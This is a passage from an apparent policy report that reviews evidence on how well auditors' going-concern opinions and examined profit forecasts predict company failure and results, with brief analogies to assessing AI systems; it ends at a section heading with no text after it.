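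In Bosman's list of the 25 largest Dutch bankruptcies, 17 companies had no going-concern warning in their last filed accounts, which were up to three years old. Weighting the bankruptcies by creditors' claims raises the share without a warning from 68% to about 80%, because those 17 include the three largest. One of the three was Royal Imtech, an engineering group with about 22,000 employees, which filed its accounts in May 2015 and went bankrupt in August.

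*Reward for failure*, by Brackley, Jabbour and colleagues for the University of Sheffield's Audit Reform Lab, examined the last audit reports of the 250 largest publicly traded UK companies that went into liquidation between 2010 and 2022. Only a quarter of the reports contained a going-concern warning or another formal reservation about the accounts.

Many of the companies had looked healthy on paper. Only 40% had reported a loss in their last accounts, and only about a quarter owed more than they owned. Auditors responded to these signs, but not reliably. They issued warnings for 26 of the 66 companies that owed more than they owned, and for 20 of the 39 that had also made a loss, so nearly half of even the weakest group collapsed without a warning.

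ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, objected to the study's account of declining audit quality, pointing to official inspections that had found a growing share of good audits since Carillion's collapse in 2018. It also blamed the government for shelving reforms that would have made directors explain how resilient their companies were. The government confirmed in January 2026 that it would not pass the reforms (Bloomberg Law, *UK Groups Warn Axing Audit Reform Risks More Corporate Collapses*, 2026). Neither of ICAEW's arguments shows that the number of missing warnings is wrong. Inspectors judge whether an auditor did the work properly, and an auditor who does can still find no reason for substantial doubt.

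Brackley and colleagues at Sheffield also compared auditors. Among the Big Four firms, which audit most large companies, KPMG had warned about 38% of its clients that collapsed, Deloitte 36%, PwC 23% and EY 20%. The smaller firms together had warned about 17% of theirs. The researchers caution against reading this as a ranking, because KPMG and Deloitte had weaker clients. About 23% of KPMG's collapsed clients had both made a loss and owed more than they owned, compared with 8% of EY's, so KPMG had more obvious cases to warn about.

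In *Changes in auditing/accounting standards and auditor's going concern reporting*, Ryu and Clifton studied 462 American companies that went bankrupt between 1990 and early 2020, checking the audit reports from about 15 months before each bankruptcy filing. The Big Four had given going-concern warnings for 42.9% of their bankrupt clients, and smaller firms for 61.7% of theirs. The Big Four's rate fell from 52.1% in the earliest period to 26.5% in the latest, though the latest figure is based on only 34 bankruptcies.

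Ryu and Clifton did not adjust for the condition of the clients, which can affect the comparison. In the Belgian data, the Big Four also missed a larger share of failures than other auditors, 71.8% against 64.9%, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Hardies and colleagues adjusted for the companies' size and finances. They also found no reliable difference between industry specialists and other auditors, or between more and less experienced partners.

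Hardies and colleagues cite two earlier studies of listed companies, by Lennox in 1999 and by Geiger and Rama in 2006, in which the largest audit firms gave fewer false alarms and missed fewer bankruptcies. *Auditor size and going concern reporting* (Berglund, Eshleman and Guo, 2018) compared similar clients of large and small auditors and found that the Big Four gave fewer false alarms but missed about as many bankruptcies as other firms. Together, these studies give some support to the view that large firms give fewer needless warnings to listed companies, but they don't consistently show that large firms are better at catching failures.

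Counting only missed failures can make an indiscriminate auditor look skilled, because an auditor can miss fewer failures by warning more clients, without getting better at telling strong companies from weak ones. Smaller American audit firms did this after 2001, according to *An Investigation of Recent Changes in Going Concern Reporting Decisions*. They missed fewer bankruptcies but gave more false alarms, while the largest firms gave fewer false alarms without missing more bankruptcies. More warnings do not always reduce missed failures, however. *There's No Place Like Home* found that smaller auditors in American states where warnings are common gave more false alarms than smaller auditors elsewhere but missed just as many failures.

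### Whether "error" is the right word

Many researchers who publish these rates object to calling them error rates. Geiger, Gold and Wallage (2021), in *Auditing Going Concern Uncertainty*, use the terms Type I error and Type II error to match the literature, but they add that neither outcome is a reporting error by the auditor, because no auditing standard has ever required a prediction. Hardies and colleagues prefer "misclassification". A false alarm may also do some good by prompting managers or lenders to rescue the company.

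A going-concern warning can be reasonable even if the company survives. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, Dutch auditors put a going-concern warning in 10.6% of their opinions, up from 3.1% the year before. Bankruptcies nationwide fell that year, from 3,209 to 2,703. Many of the warnings probably turned out to be false alarms, but it would be hard to argue that auditors should have been confident about the coming year.

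Brackley and colleagues also treat the opinion as "a warning not a prediction", but they argue that auditors should therefore give it readily, since it expresses only doubt. Nearly every company that collapses should then have received one, except where directors hid information or the cause was sudden and unforeseeable. On this view, the auditors' usual defense, that the opinion is only a warning, works much better for false alarms than for missed failures. A collapse soon after a clean report suggests that there was something to doubt, and the auditor has to explain why it was not visible.

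A long record of outcomes can show how much risk "substantial doubt" has meant in practice, although no single outcome can show that an auditor was wrong to have it. In Carson's data, companies that received the warning had a 1.7% chance of going bankrupt within a year. That seems very low for "substantial doubt", especially since the FASB's rule for managers sets the threshold at a probable failure to pay debts. But a company can fail to pay its debts without going bankrupt, for instance by persuading its lenders to accept less or wait longer, and Bosman notes that warned companies may restructure or refinance in this way. The record therefore shows that auditors' warnings are a poor guide to bankruptcy in the coming year, but not how often the companies were in the kind of trouble the auditors had in mind.

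The case for calling a missed failure an error is strongest when the accounts the auditor had just checked showed signs of trouble. This was true of 19 companies in the Sheffield study that had made a loss, owed more than they owned, and collapsed without a warning from the auditor.

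## Whether the opinion adds information, and how far ahead it reaches

A going-concern opinion could be wrong most of the time and still be useful if it contained information that outsiders could not work out for themselves. A lender without an auditor's inside access can still build a model that estimates a company's chance of default from the record of past defaults and ratios calculated from its published accounts, such as debt to assets. If auditors' access is worth much, their opinions should predict failure better than such a model, or at least improve its predictions when added to it.

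### Scoring a warning against a model

Researchers commonly compare predictors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. Suppose a model puts the default risk of five companies at 30%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 2%, and the companies at 30% and 10% later default. A lender could set the threshold for a warning at any of the five scores:

| Warn every company at or above | Defaulting companies warned | Surviving companies warned |
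|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| 20% | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 10% | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 5% | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| 2% | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

The ROC curve plots the share of defaulting companies that drew a warning against the share of surviving companies that did, and here the area under it is 0.83. This is because the defaulting company had the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one defaulting and one surviving company. LSEG, a financial data company that grades its own credit models this way, explains that a perfect model would have an area of 1 and random guessing would have an area of 0.5.

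An audit opinion has only one threshold, because the auditor either warns or does not. The AUC compares a randomly chosen bankrupt company with a randomly chosen survivor, and a pair counts as half if both have the same kind of report. In Carson's American data, only the bankrupt company would have a warning in about 51% of pairs, only the survivor would have one in 6%, and the reports would match in the other 43%, which gives an AUC of about 0.72. The AUC ignores the base rate, so it can be fairly high even when nearly all the warnings are false alarms.

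### What opinions add to public data

In *Do going concern opinions provide incremental information to predict corporate defaults?*, Gutiérrez, Krupa and colleagues (2020) used American data from 1996 to 2015 and found no difference in predictive power between going-concern opinions alone and a model of financial ratios. This is a modest result for auditors, who see the accounts behind the ratios and much other information. But an auditor must give a yes-or-no opinion, whereas a model can rank companies by degree of risk. A company that the auditor considers barely safe gets the same clean report as one with no debts. The comparison therefore measures the information in the opinion, which may be much less than the auditor knows.

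The opinions and the ratios also picked out partly different companies, so they worked better together. Adding opinions improved several models, including some that already used share prices, credit ratings or ready-made estimates of default risk. In a model with both ratios and market data, adding opinions raised the number of defaults predicted by 4.4%. Gutiérrez and colleagues report that Type II errors did not increase. They must mean false alarms, which auditing research calls Type I errors, because a model that catches more defaults cannot also miss more.

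*Financial regulation and bankruptcy prediction* (2025) adds stock analysts' earnings forecasts to the comparison. It covers American companies from 1992 to 2018 and controls for accounting and market indicators, the number of analysts following each company, and the accuracy, bias and variation of their forecasts. Companies with a going-concern opinion still had a 20% to 56% higher probability of bankruptcy, and including the opinions raised the model's explanatory power by 12% to 18%. If the increase in probability is relative, a warning would raise a 2% risk to between 2.4% and 3.1%. This is far smaller than the eightfold gap between warned and unwarned companies in Carson's raw figures, which suggests that most of that gap reflects trouble outsiders can also see. Opinions were particularly valuable where few analysts followed a company or their forecasts were imprecise.

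Some public information never appears in accounts or analysts' forecasts. *#Fail* used deep learning to measure the pessimism of social media posts about companies. That pessimism predicted failure even after the study allowed for market signals such as the volume of bets against a company's shares, and the link was strongest among smaller companies, which publish less. An auditor's apparent advantage over the public therefore depends partly on how much public information the comparison includes.

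### What investors had already heard

Share prices offer another test, because a warning that tells investors something new should make the price fall. Earlier research found large falls, but *Measuring the market response to going concern modifications* (Myers, Shipman and colleagues, 2018) attributes much of the effect to other news. Most companies released the warning with their annual earnings, and a troubled company's earnings announcement often contains other bad news, such as a broken loan agreement.

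To separate the effect of the auditor's warning from that of the earnings news, Myers and colleagues studied companies that announced their earnings first and published the warning later. When the warning came out, the further fall in the share price was statistically weak and much smaller than earlier research had suggested. Investors seemed to anticipate bankruptcy from what managers disclosed with the earnings, whether or not the warning came with it. These companies were a reasonable comparison because their earnings surprises and later bankruptcy rates were similar to those of companies that published the warning with their earnings.

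When Myers and colleagues matched companies that had received auditors' warnings with unwarned ones that had similar profits, debts and distress scores, about 9.0% of the warned companies went bankrupt, compared with about 0.5% of the others. The auditors were evidently responding to problems that these measures did not capture. Myers and colleagues suggest breaches of debt contracts, supply problems or difficulty raising money. Because of this difference, they decided against using unwarned companies as the comparison.

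Both results can be true, because auditors can know much more than the ratios show, yet investors may have learned most of it from another source by the time the opinion appears. Even if prices react weakly to the opinion, the audit may still have contributed information. American rules require managers to disclose the difficulties behind a going-concern warning, so an earnings announcement may include some bad news because the auditor had already raised it. Anyone studying share prices would attribute that news to the managers.

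### Warnings that come true after the first year

Auditing standards set a horizon of about twelve months, but some investors want a longer one. In a 2012 survey by an advisory group to the PCAOB, 27.5% of respondents favored one to three years, while 60% preferred one year plus any later events the auditor could foresee. Some people doubt that auditors can predict that far ahead.

In a chapter written with Anna Gold, Pelja (2022), in *Essays on Corporate Distress and Bankruptcy*, tested how far existing opinions already reach. The data cover 66,662 company-years for American companies outside the financial sector, with opinions from 2000 to 2019. After adjustments for each company's size, financial condition, stock exchange and type of auditor, the results imply these odds of bankruptcy for a company with a warning, relative to one with a clean report:

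| Time since the opinion | Relative odds of bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Up to 12 months | 24 times |
| 12 to 24 months | 3.1 times |
| 24 to 36 months | 1.4 times |

The first figure is higher than the roughly ninefold gap in the unadjusted data. Auditors give most warnings to very small companies, and small companies were less likely to file for bankruptcy than larger ones in similar condition. The figures for later years leave out bankruptcies that had already happened, so they show that warnings which looked like false alarms after twelve months still contained information. When Pelja added many more financial variables, the opinions still improved predictions for two years but not for a third.

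Among companies that eventually went bankrupt, the median time from a warning to bankruptcy was 29 months, compared with 58 months from a clean report. Under a one-year test, most of those warnings would therefore count as false alarms.

Auditors probably reported a bad condition that then lasted, rather than foreseeing these later failures in any detail. Warnings that cited losses, a shortage of cash or a default on debt were the most consistent predictors. Doubts about the business model had no reliable link to later bankruptcy, although they sound like the longest-range concern. Pelja notes that rarer concerns are harder to test, but rarity does not seem to explain this result, because auditors cited the business model in 28% of warnings and defaults in only 10%. Present facts that an auditor can check, such as a missed payment, seem to have been better long-range evidence than judgments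 about the company's strategy. How long such facts remain useful depends on how slowly the company changes, and the expiry date of an AI safety certificate would depend on the same thing.

Old opinions also remain informative after the auditor issues a new one. Pelja compared companies' odds of bankruptcy in the coming year with those of companies that had received two clean reports in a row. The odds were about 39 times as high after a new warning, 16 times as high after a repeated warning, and three times as high when the auditor had just withdrawn a warning. A lender who reads only the latest report would miss that last difference, because the latest report is clean in both groups.

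### Asking directors to look further ahead

Britain requires directors, not auditors, to make the longer-term assessment. The Financial Reporting Council, which oversees the governance code for British listed companies, introduced a viability statement for financial years beginning on or after October 1, 2014. Directors of companies with a premium listing in London, the category with the strictest rules, must choose a period significantly longer than twelve months and explain why it is appropriate. Most choose three years. The directors then state whether they reasonably expect the company to keep operating and pay its debts throughout that period.

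*The Effectiveness of the UK's Viability Statement in Providing Early Warning Signs*, by Wang, Alam and colleagues, examined 2,165 annual reports from 408 non-financial companies, for years ending between October 2015 and September 2021. Directors failed to confirm viability in only 1.5% of the reports, or about 33. Those companies had a higher risk of default for up to five years afterward, even after adjustments for their finances and any going-concern warning from the auditor. An auditor's warning was a stronger signal for the first two years but then faded. In 48% of the reports without a confirmation, the auditor had given no warning, so directors sometimes declined to vouch for the next few years even when the auditor had no serious doubt about the next year.

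About 33 reports is a small basis for such a conclusion, and they include reports from companies that published no viability statement as well as from companies whose directors said they could not give the confirmation. Actual failures were too rare among these companies to study, so Wang and colleagues estimated default risk, largely from share prices and debts, and ranked the companies by it. The median company's estimated risk was practically zero, so much of the ranking is among companies that were all very unlikely to default.

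The other 98.5% of reports are harder to use. Companies whose directors chose a longer period had a somewhat lower risk of default the next year, but the link disappeared by the third year. Statements that were longer, harder to read and less negative in tone were associated with higher risk. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that managers use the wording to influence readers.

The requirement may also have improved the audit. After it took effect, auditors became more likely to give going-concern warnings to distressed British companies, relative to similar companies in the European Union. Wang and colleagues believe the directors' longer-term assessments gave auditors better evidence. If so, one way to help auditors look further ahead is to require managers to produce a longer-term assessment for them to examine.

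### Silicon Valley Bank

A longer horizon would not have helped with Silicon Valley Bank. KPMG signed its clean report on February 24, 2023, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG stands by audits of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank* (2023), and regulators closed the bank two weeks later, on March 10. Blumenthal and Johnson (2023), the senators who opened an inquiry that May, pointed out to KPMG in a letter that it had also given clean reports to Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, which failed the same spring.

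*This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives the fullest account of what KPMG knew. Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term, government-backed bonds, whose market value fell as interest rates rose in 2022. Accounting rules let the bank record many of these bonds at close to their cost, provided it intended to hold them to maturity and was able to. At the end of 2022, the bank's accounts listed those bonds at $91.3 billion, while their market value was $76.2 billion. Selling even some of them early would have forced the bank to recognize the loss on all of them.

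On March 8, short of cash, the bank sold its other bonds and tried to raise new capital. The news frightened its depositors, who withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked for another $100 billion by the following morning.

Much of the danger was visible when KPMG signed. The auditors had tested the bonds' market value and knew about the $15.1 billion loss. The Wall Street Journal (2023) reported that deposits had fallen by $25 billion, or 13%, in the last nine months of 2022. The bank's deposits were 94% uninsured, so most of its customers' money was at risk if they were slow to withdraw it. The share price had fallen by about 66% in 2022. KPMG knew that the Federal Reserve had criticized the bank's risk management and that the bank had gone eight months without a chief risk officer. Two days before signing, KPMG's lead partner on the audit emailed colleagues a newspaper article about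 the bond losses and the investors betting against the bank.

The day before signing, KPMG completed a checklist of 64 events or conditions that might threaten the bank's survival and answered "no" to every one. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that at least six appeared to exist, including exposure to volatile markets and regulatory inquiries into the bank's operations. KPMG disputes five. It accepts that it should have answered "yes" to the question about a share-price fall of more than 20%, and calls its "no" a documentation error. A "yes" would not have required a going-concern warning, but the auditors would have had to write down why the condition did not threaten the bank.

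In its defense, KPMG said the audit could not take account of unanticipated events after the signing, according to a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *KPMG stands by audits of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank* (2023). Its American head blamed "market-driven events" in the days that followed. The lead partner told the subcommittee that the bonds carried no credit risk and would pay in full at maturity, so the loss would eventually reverse. KPMG also noted that bank regulators had considered the bank unlikely to fail.

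The defense is persuasive about the timing of the run, which nobody could have predicted from the accounts. It is weaker about the bank's vulnerability to one. The argument that the loss would reverse held only if the bank could keep the bonds, which depended on depositors who could withdraw their money within a day. Under AS 2415, the auditor has to consider whether a company can pay its debts without selling a substantial part of its assets outside the ordinary course of business. The depositors' likely behavior was therefore relevant to that assessment.

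It is less clear whether KPMG should have issued a warning. The subcommittee's staff took no position on whether the firm had broken auditing standards, and the official reviews of the bank failures did not suggest that KPMG had contributed to them. Bloomberg Government's *KPMG’s Work for Silicon Valley Bank Exposes Audit Limits* (2025) reports that the PCAOB reviewed bank audits after the failures and found that some auditors had not reconsidered their risk assessments or going-concern conclusions as markets changed, but that it did not name the firms.

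Kris Bennatti, who runs the investment research company Hudson Labs, told Bloomberg Government that the bank had described its risks in its own annual filing and that critics misunderstood what audit reports were for. If readers could already find the risks there, the clean report added little to what they knew about whether the bank would survive. KPMG highlighted possible loan losses as a critical matter in its report, but not the bond losses or the unreliable deposits, as Fox Business' *Auditors didn’t flag risks building up in banks* noted. Short sellers had been publicizing the bond losses since January. The auditor had access to the board's minutes and knew what regulators were telling the bank, but its report gave depositors less warning than the short sellers did.

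Jim Cox, a law professor at Duke University, suggested to Bloomberg Government that auditors list the facts supporting their view that a company is viable and any vulnerabilities that could undermine it. For Silicon Valley Bank, KPMG could have listed the bonds' guaranteed repayment as a strength and the uninsured deposits as a vulnerability, without having to predict a run.

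## What examining a forecast does to its accuracy

In a forecast examination, managers make the prediction, and an accountant can object to it before investors see it. Researchers can measure whether this makes forecasts more accurate. Companies selling shares to the public for the first time often print a profit forecast in the prospectus, the document that describes the offer, and publish their actual profit about a year later.

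Suppose a bakery chain is going public and forecasts a profit of $10 million next year, after opening eight new shops. An accountant examining the forecast recalculates the figures to check that the profit follows from the assumptions. The forecast must also use the same accounting policies as the company's ordinary accounts. If the chain normally counts a gift card as a sale when the customer spends it, it can't count the card earlier in the forecast. The accountant spends the most effort on the assumptions that most affect profit. For the new shops, the accountant checks for signed leases and compares the assumed sales with what earlier shops took in their first year. For flour, the accountant may find a contract that fixes the price until June. The accountant also looks for omissions, such as a rise in the minimum wage that is already law.

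Nobody can check the price of flour after June, or whether a rival will open across the street. Managers can also be optimistic within the range that the evidence supports. If earlier shops took between $800,000 and $1.2 million in their first year, managers who assume $1.1 million for all eight are being hopeful, but the accountant would struggle to call the figure unsupported. *Corporate Boards, Audit Committees and Quality of Financial Disclosure in IPOs* (Ahmad Zaluki and Wan Hussin, 2009) cites a Malaysian standard under which auditors should refuse or withdraw from the work when the assumptions are "clearly unrealistic". Many assumptions are too optimistic without meeting that description.

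### Bias and accuracy

Forecast bias is a tendency to miss in one direction. Forecast accuracy is how close the forecasts come to the results, whichever side they fall on. Levinson (2011), in *An Analysis of the Accuracy and Determinants of Earnings Forecasts*, gives the usual formula for one company's error:

error = (actual profit − forecast profit) ÷ size of the forecast

Researchers measure bias by averaging these errors across companies. They measure accuracy the same way but drop the minus signs first, so that a 30% shortfall and a 30% surplus don't cancel out.

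Suppose five companies could each honestly expect a profit of $10 million, but all of them forecast $12 million to attract investors. Events that nobody foresaw then push their profits up or down:

| Company | Actual profit ($m) | Miss if the forecast was 12 | Miss if the forecast was 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −7 | −5 |
| B | 7 | −5 | −3 |
| C | 10 | −2 | 0 |
| D | 13 | +1 | +3 |
| E | 15 | +3 | +5 |
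| Average miss (bias) | | −2 | 0 |
| Average size of miss | | 3.6 | 3.2 |

If an examiner made all five companies forecast $10 million, the bias would disappear completely, but the average size of the miss would fall by only about a tenth. D and E had good years, so the honest forecast is further from their results than the inflated one.

The average squared miss always equals the square of the bias plus the variance, which measures how widely the misses scatter around their own average. With the inflated forecasts, that is:

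17.6 = 2² + 13.6

Honest forecasts remove the squared bias (2²) and leave the scatter (13.6). Examining the managers' optimism therefore improves accuracy a great deal only if the bias is large compared with the scatter. The usual measure, the average miss as a percentage of the forecast, can hide the gain. In the example, it rises from 30% to 32% because the honest forecasts are lower, which makes the denominator smaller.

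### The Canadian rule change of 1989

Canadian regulators did not let companies include a profit forecast in the prospectus for a first sale of shares until 1982. At first, accountants reviewed these forecasts. A review is a lighter check than an audit and gives limited assurance. A 1989 regulation required an audit instead.

Managers who are selling shares have a reason to forecast high, since investors pay more for a promising company and bear the loss if it disappoints. In theory, an auditor's involvement should restrain this moral hazard, and regulators also expected it to make forecasts more accurate. McConomy (1998), in *Bias and Accuracy of Management Earnings Forecasts*, tested both expectations on the prospectuses of Canadian companies going public. Audited forecasts had significantly less optimistic bias than reviewed ones, but the improvement in accuracy was only marginally significant.

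"Marginally significant" describes the strength of the evidence, not the size of the improvement. If a few companies miss by enormous percentages, even a large average gain is hard to tell from chance. *Auditor Quality and the Accuracy of Management Earnings Forecasts* (Clarkson, 2000) studied companies listing in Toronto from 1984 to 1987, when accountants reviewed the forecasts, and from 1992 to 1995, when they audited them. The average size of the error fell from 89.3% in the first period to 23.1% in the second, according to Levinson's compilation of 28 studies.

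These raw averages show a large improvement, but they aren't adjusted for changes in the economy or in the kinds of company going public. Companies with tiny forecasts can also dominate the averages. A company that forecasts a profit of $100,000 and loses $1 million has missed by 1,100%. Canadian forecasts may well have become more accurate after 1989, but the evidence that audits caused this is weak.

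The evidence on bias is stronger, though audits could have reduced it in several ways. Auditors may have talked managers out of hopeful assumptions, or managers may have been more careful because they knew someone would ask for evidence. The most inflated forecasts may also never have reached investors. The British Columbia Securities Commission's *NPS 48* (1992), the text of a national policy in force from 1993, left companies free not to publish a forecast. If they included one in a prospectus, the auditor's report on it could not contain any reservations. Withholding inflated forecasts would have helped investors, but it would have lowered the average bias without any company forecasting more carefully.

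Published forecasts are also an unusual sample, because companies choose whether to publish them. Cormier, Lapointe-Antunes and McConomy (2014) found that better-governed Canadian companies were less likely to include a voluntary forecast in their prospectuses.

Canadian regulators used rules as well as auditors to keep forecasts close to the evidence. The 1993 policy barred forecasts beyond the point to which managers could reasonably estimate results, normally the end of the next financial year. The assumptions could be no more than 120 days old when the company filed the document. A property company could not forecast a gain from rising building values, but it could show how its results would change if those values rose or fell by the same amount.

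Companies also had to compare the forecast with the results item by item. If total sales matched the forecast but came from a different mix of products, the company had to explain the difference. This guarded against forecasts that were right only by luck. If an important assumption changed, the company had to withdraw the forecast and issue a new one, but the British Columbia Securities Commission only encouraged it to obtain an auditor's report on the replacement. Investors could therefore end up relying on a replacement that no auditor had examined. The Canadian Securities Administrators' *Rescission of National Policy 48 Future-Oriented Financial Information* (2007) describes the broader rules that were to replace the policy at the end of that year.

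*Management disclosure bias and audit services* (Hartnett, 2006) found, by contrast, that the level of the accountant's engagement did not explain which forecasts in Australian prospectuses were biased. One reason may be that there was little optimism to remove. Across the full sample, managers did not overestimate profits, and some forecasts were too low.

Hartnett also compared companies with one another, whereas in Canada a regulation changed the accountant's task for every company that published a forecast. If the companies with the most doubtful forecasts had the most thorough examinations, this comparison could have missed a real benefit. Hartnett contrasts the results with those from elsewhere and warns against generalizing from one setting to another.

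### Who audits the company

Many studies of forecasts compare large audit firms with small ones. Whether a deeper examination helps is a separate question, although the two overlap in Clarkson's data. When accountants only reviewed forecasts, audit firm size made no significant difference to accuracy after allowing for business risk. After audits became compulsory, clients of the Big Six, then the largest firms, had smaller errors than other companies. The change between the two periods was statistically significant.

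An auditor's skill may therefore matter only when the engagement requires enough work to use it. That would be evidence that examining a forecast can make it more accurate as well as less biased. But the large firms also had more reputation to lose, and once they had to audit forecasts, they may have turned away companies whose profits were hard to predict. Their clients' forecasts would then have been more accurate even if the auditors changed nothing.

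In Australia, clients of smaller audit firms overestimated their profits more and made larger forecast errors. Hartnett found the same link between audit firm size and bias in naive forecasts, which apply a mechanical rule, such as assuming that next year's profit will equal last year's. The past profits came from managers, who had "normalized" them by adjusting for items they considered unusual. Because naive forecasts involve no judgment about the future, the difference between audit firms must come at least partly from the past figures or from the kinds of client each firm attracts. Large firms may have been better at the ordinary audit work of stopping managers from inflating last year's profit.

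The wider literature is inconsistent. Of the studies Levinson reviews, four found that clients of the largest audit firms had more accurate forecasts, two found that they had less accurate ones, and nine found no clear link. Among 235 Malaysian listings, Ahmad Zaluki and Wan Hussin found no significant difference in a direct comparison and a weak advantage for the large firms in some of their statistical models.

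*Audit quality and attributes of management earnings forecasts* (2017) is an even less direct guide to what an examination does, because it is about who audits a company's accounts, not whether anyone examined its forecasts. Companies with Big Five auditors issued less precise forecasts, with larger errors and a downward bias. The study suggests that managers were acting strategically. A manager who expects a profit of $10 million may announce "at least $8 million" to be sure of beating the forecast.

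Managers can also bring the reported profit closer to the forecast, for example by booking some sales early. Cormier and colleagues examined this practice, known as earnings management, among Canadian companies going public. A strict auditor leaves less room for it, so managers may make vaguer or more cautious forecasts. The auditor's clients may then miss their forecasts by more, even though their accounts are more reliable. A small forecast error is good evidence of forecasting skill only if the managers could not adjust the result. An accountant who examined the forecast and later audits the accounts may also have a reason to want the profit to match the forecast.

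### The errors that remain

Forecast errors can be large even when there is little bias left to remove, as in Malaysia. During the period Ahmad Zaluki and Wan Hussin studied, companies listing on the Malaysian exchange's two main boards had to publish a profit forecast, and auditors attested to it. Of 57 companies that listed in 2005 and had reported results by July 2006, 32 fell short of their forecasts.

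The figure concerned regulators, but about half of all honest forecasts should turn out too high. If each company had an even chance of falling short, there would be about a one in five chance that 32 or more of the 57 did. The size of the shortfalls is more worrying, since more than half exceeded 20%.

For the 235 companies that listed between 1999 and 2006, Ahmad Zaluki and Wan Hussin found an average error of −3.5%, which was not statistically different from zero. The average absolute error was 23.8%, so bias accounted for at most about 2% of the average squared error, and removing it would have made almost no difference to accuracy. The average forecast horizon was only eight months.

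Most companies did better than that average suggests. The median absolute error was 9.1%, and 57% of companies came within 10% of their forecast. The exchange required an explanation for larger errors. A minority of extreme cases, including one company that beat its forecast by 451%, pulled the average up. The auditors may have prevented a good deal of optimism, but the data can't show this because they include no unexamined forecasts for comparison.

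Errors also grow with the horizon. Companies joining AltX, a Johannesburg exchange for small and risky businesses, generally have to forecast two years of profits. A designated adviser, who need not be an auditor, gives the forecast a fairly light inspection. Levinson studied 67 companies that listed between 2003 and 2009:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | +6.6% | −33.6% |
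| Average size of error | 43.4% | 103% |

In the first year the companies slightly underestimated their profits on average, but in the second they overestimated them by a third. Managers had orders and budgets only for the first year, so they may have been careful about that year and hopeful about the next. If so, an accountant examining the forecasts would have more optimism to remove in the second year but less evidence with which to challenge it. Even in the second year, bias made up at most about a tenth of the average squared error.

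These results fit the simplest explanation for what happened in Canada. An accountant can ask managers for the evidence behind an assumption, which makes it harder for them to publish a figure they do not believe. But no evidence yet exists that a customer will leave next spring. The accountant also cannot know what the managers believe, so the examination restrains dishonesty only where the evidence contradicts it. Random variation may have hidden part of the improvement in accuracy, and earnings management makes accuracy harder to measure, but an examination still ends before the events that cause many of the errors.

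The value of removing bias depends on how many forecasts a reader relies on. An investor who bought all five companies in the earlier example would have expected a profit of $60 million based on the inflated forecasts and $50 million based on the honest ones, and the companies earned $50 million. An investor who bought only one company would have faced almost as much uncertainty with an honest forecast as with an inflated one. Similarly, a regulator overseeing many AI systems could benefit considerably from assessors who removed the developers' optimism, as long as the same unforeseen event did not affect all the systems at once. A hospital that depends on a single system would benefit much less.

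## Why auditors hold back warnings

An auditor who doubts that a client will survive has to decide whether to say so publicly. If the auditor warns and the client survives, the client may hire someone else. If the auditor gives a clean report and the client collapses, investors may sue. How often auditors warn therefore depends on the consequences they face for mistakes, as well as on what they know.

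### The cost-ratio rule

Suppose that a missed failure costs the auditor B, a false alarm costs A, and a correct report costs nothing. The auditor puts the probability of failure at p. A clean report then has an expected cost of pB, because it is a mistake only if the company fails, and a warning has an expected cost of (1 − p)A. Warning is the cheaper choice when:

pB > (1 − p)A, or p > A ÷ (A + B)

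If a missed failure is nine times as bad for an auditor as a false alarm, the auditor is better off warning once the probability of failure exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. If it is 49 times as bad, the threshold is 2%. Two auditors facing these different ratios could read the same accounts and agree that a company has a 5% chance of failing, but only the auditor with the 2% threshold would issue a warning.

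A and B are costs to the auditor, not to society. Suppose a warning before a collapse would save lenders and suppliers $99 million, while a needless warning would cost the company and its workers $1 million. The public would then want a warning whenever the risk exceeded 1%. An auditor with a threshold of 10% would give clean reports to companies with risks between 1% and 10%. Conversely, an auditor who fears a ruinous lawsuit may issue warnings that the public would not want.

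An auditor pays for a missed failure only if someone sues or a regulator investigates, so a one in ten chance of losing $90 million is an expected loss of $9 million. If a false alarm costs $1 million, warning is cheaper than staying silent once the chance of failure exceeds 10%. A new law that halved the chance of having to pay would raise that threshold to 18%. A false alarm mainly costs the auditor the client's future fees, though some auditors also fear causing the failure they predict. A correct warning costs less because a bankrupt client would have stopped paying anyway.

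The American record doesn't show a general reluctance to warn. In Carson's count, only 1.7% of the companies that received warnings went bankrupt within a year. If auditors warned every company whose chance of bankruptcy was above a single threshold, that threshold must have been below 1.7%. They would then have been acting as if a missed bankruptcy were more than 58 times as bad for them as a false alarm.

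Auditors probably don't apply a single threshold, however, and they also worry about failures short of bankruptcy. Most of the warnings went to small companies, whose fees an auditor can more easily afford to lose. A large client's fees are a stronger reason to stay silent, although its collapse would also bring larger lawsuits.

### Clients who leave

Companies dismiss their auditors more often after a going-concern warning, but some of this turnover is not punishment. A company in trouble may want a cheaper auditor, and auditors sometimes resign from clients that seem likely to collapse.

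Belgian companies must engage an audit firm for three years at a time, so a client can threaten to leave more credibly in the third year than in the first two. *Going-Concern Opinions, Auditor Switching, and the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Effect* (Vanstraelen, 2003) found that these clients were four times as likely to switch auditors at the end of the term if they received a warning in the final year rather than earlier.

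A company's finances should not depend on how long its auditor's contract has left, so the gap suggests that many clients were reacting to the warning. Part of the gap may arise because a company warned in the first year has had two years to recover and may have no complaint about its auditor by the end of the term. In either case, an auditor who gives a warning in the third year is more likely to lose the client. This evidence about clients' behavior does not by itself show that auditors gave fewer warnings in the third year.

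Switching auditors helps a company avoid a warning only if the new auditor is more lenient. To measure the effect, we have to compare the new auditors' reports with those the old auditors would have written. Suppose 100 companies switch after a warning and 70 of them get another one. If the old auditors would have warned 80 of the 100 again, switching spared ten companies a warning, even though most were warned again.

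Lennox (2000) estimated what reports British companies would have received if they had made the opposite decision about switching auditors. Unfavorable reports would have been more common, so the paper concluded that clients do shop successfully for opinions. This includes companies that stayed, because a client can avoid a warning by keeping a lenient auditor. Nobody can observe these hypothetical reports, so the result depends on how well the statistical model predicts them.

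### Lawsuits and scandals

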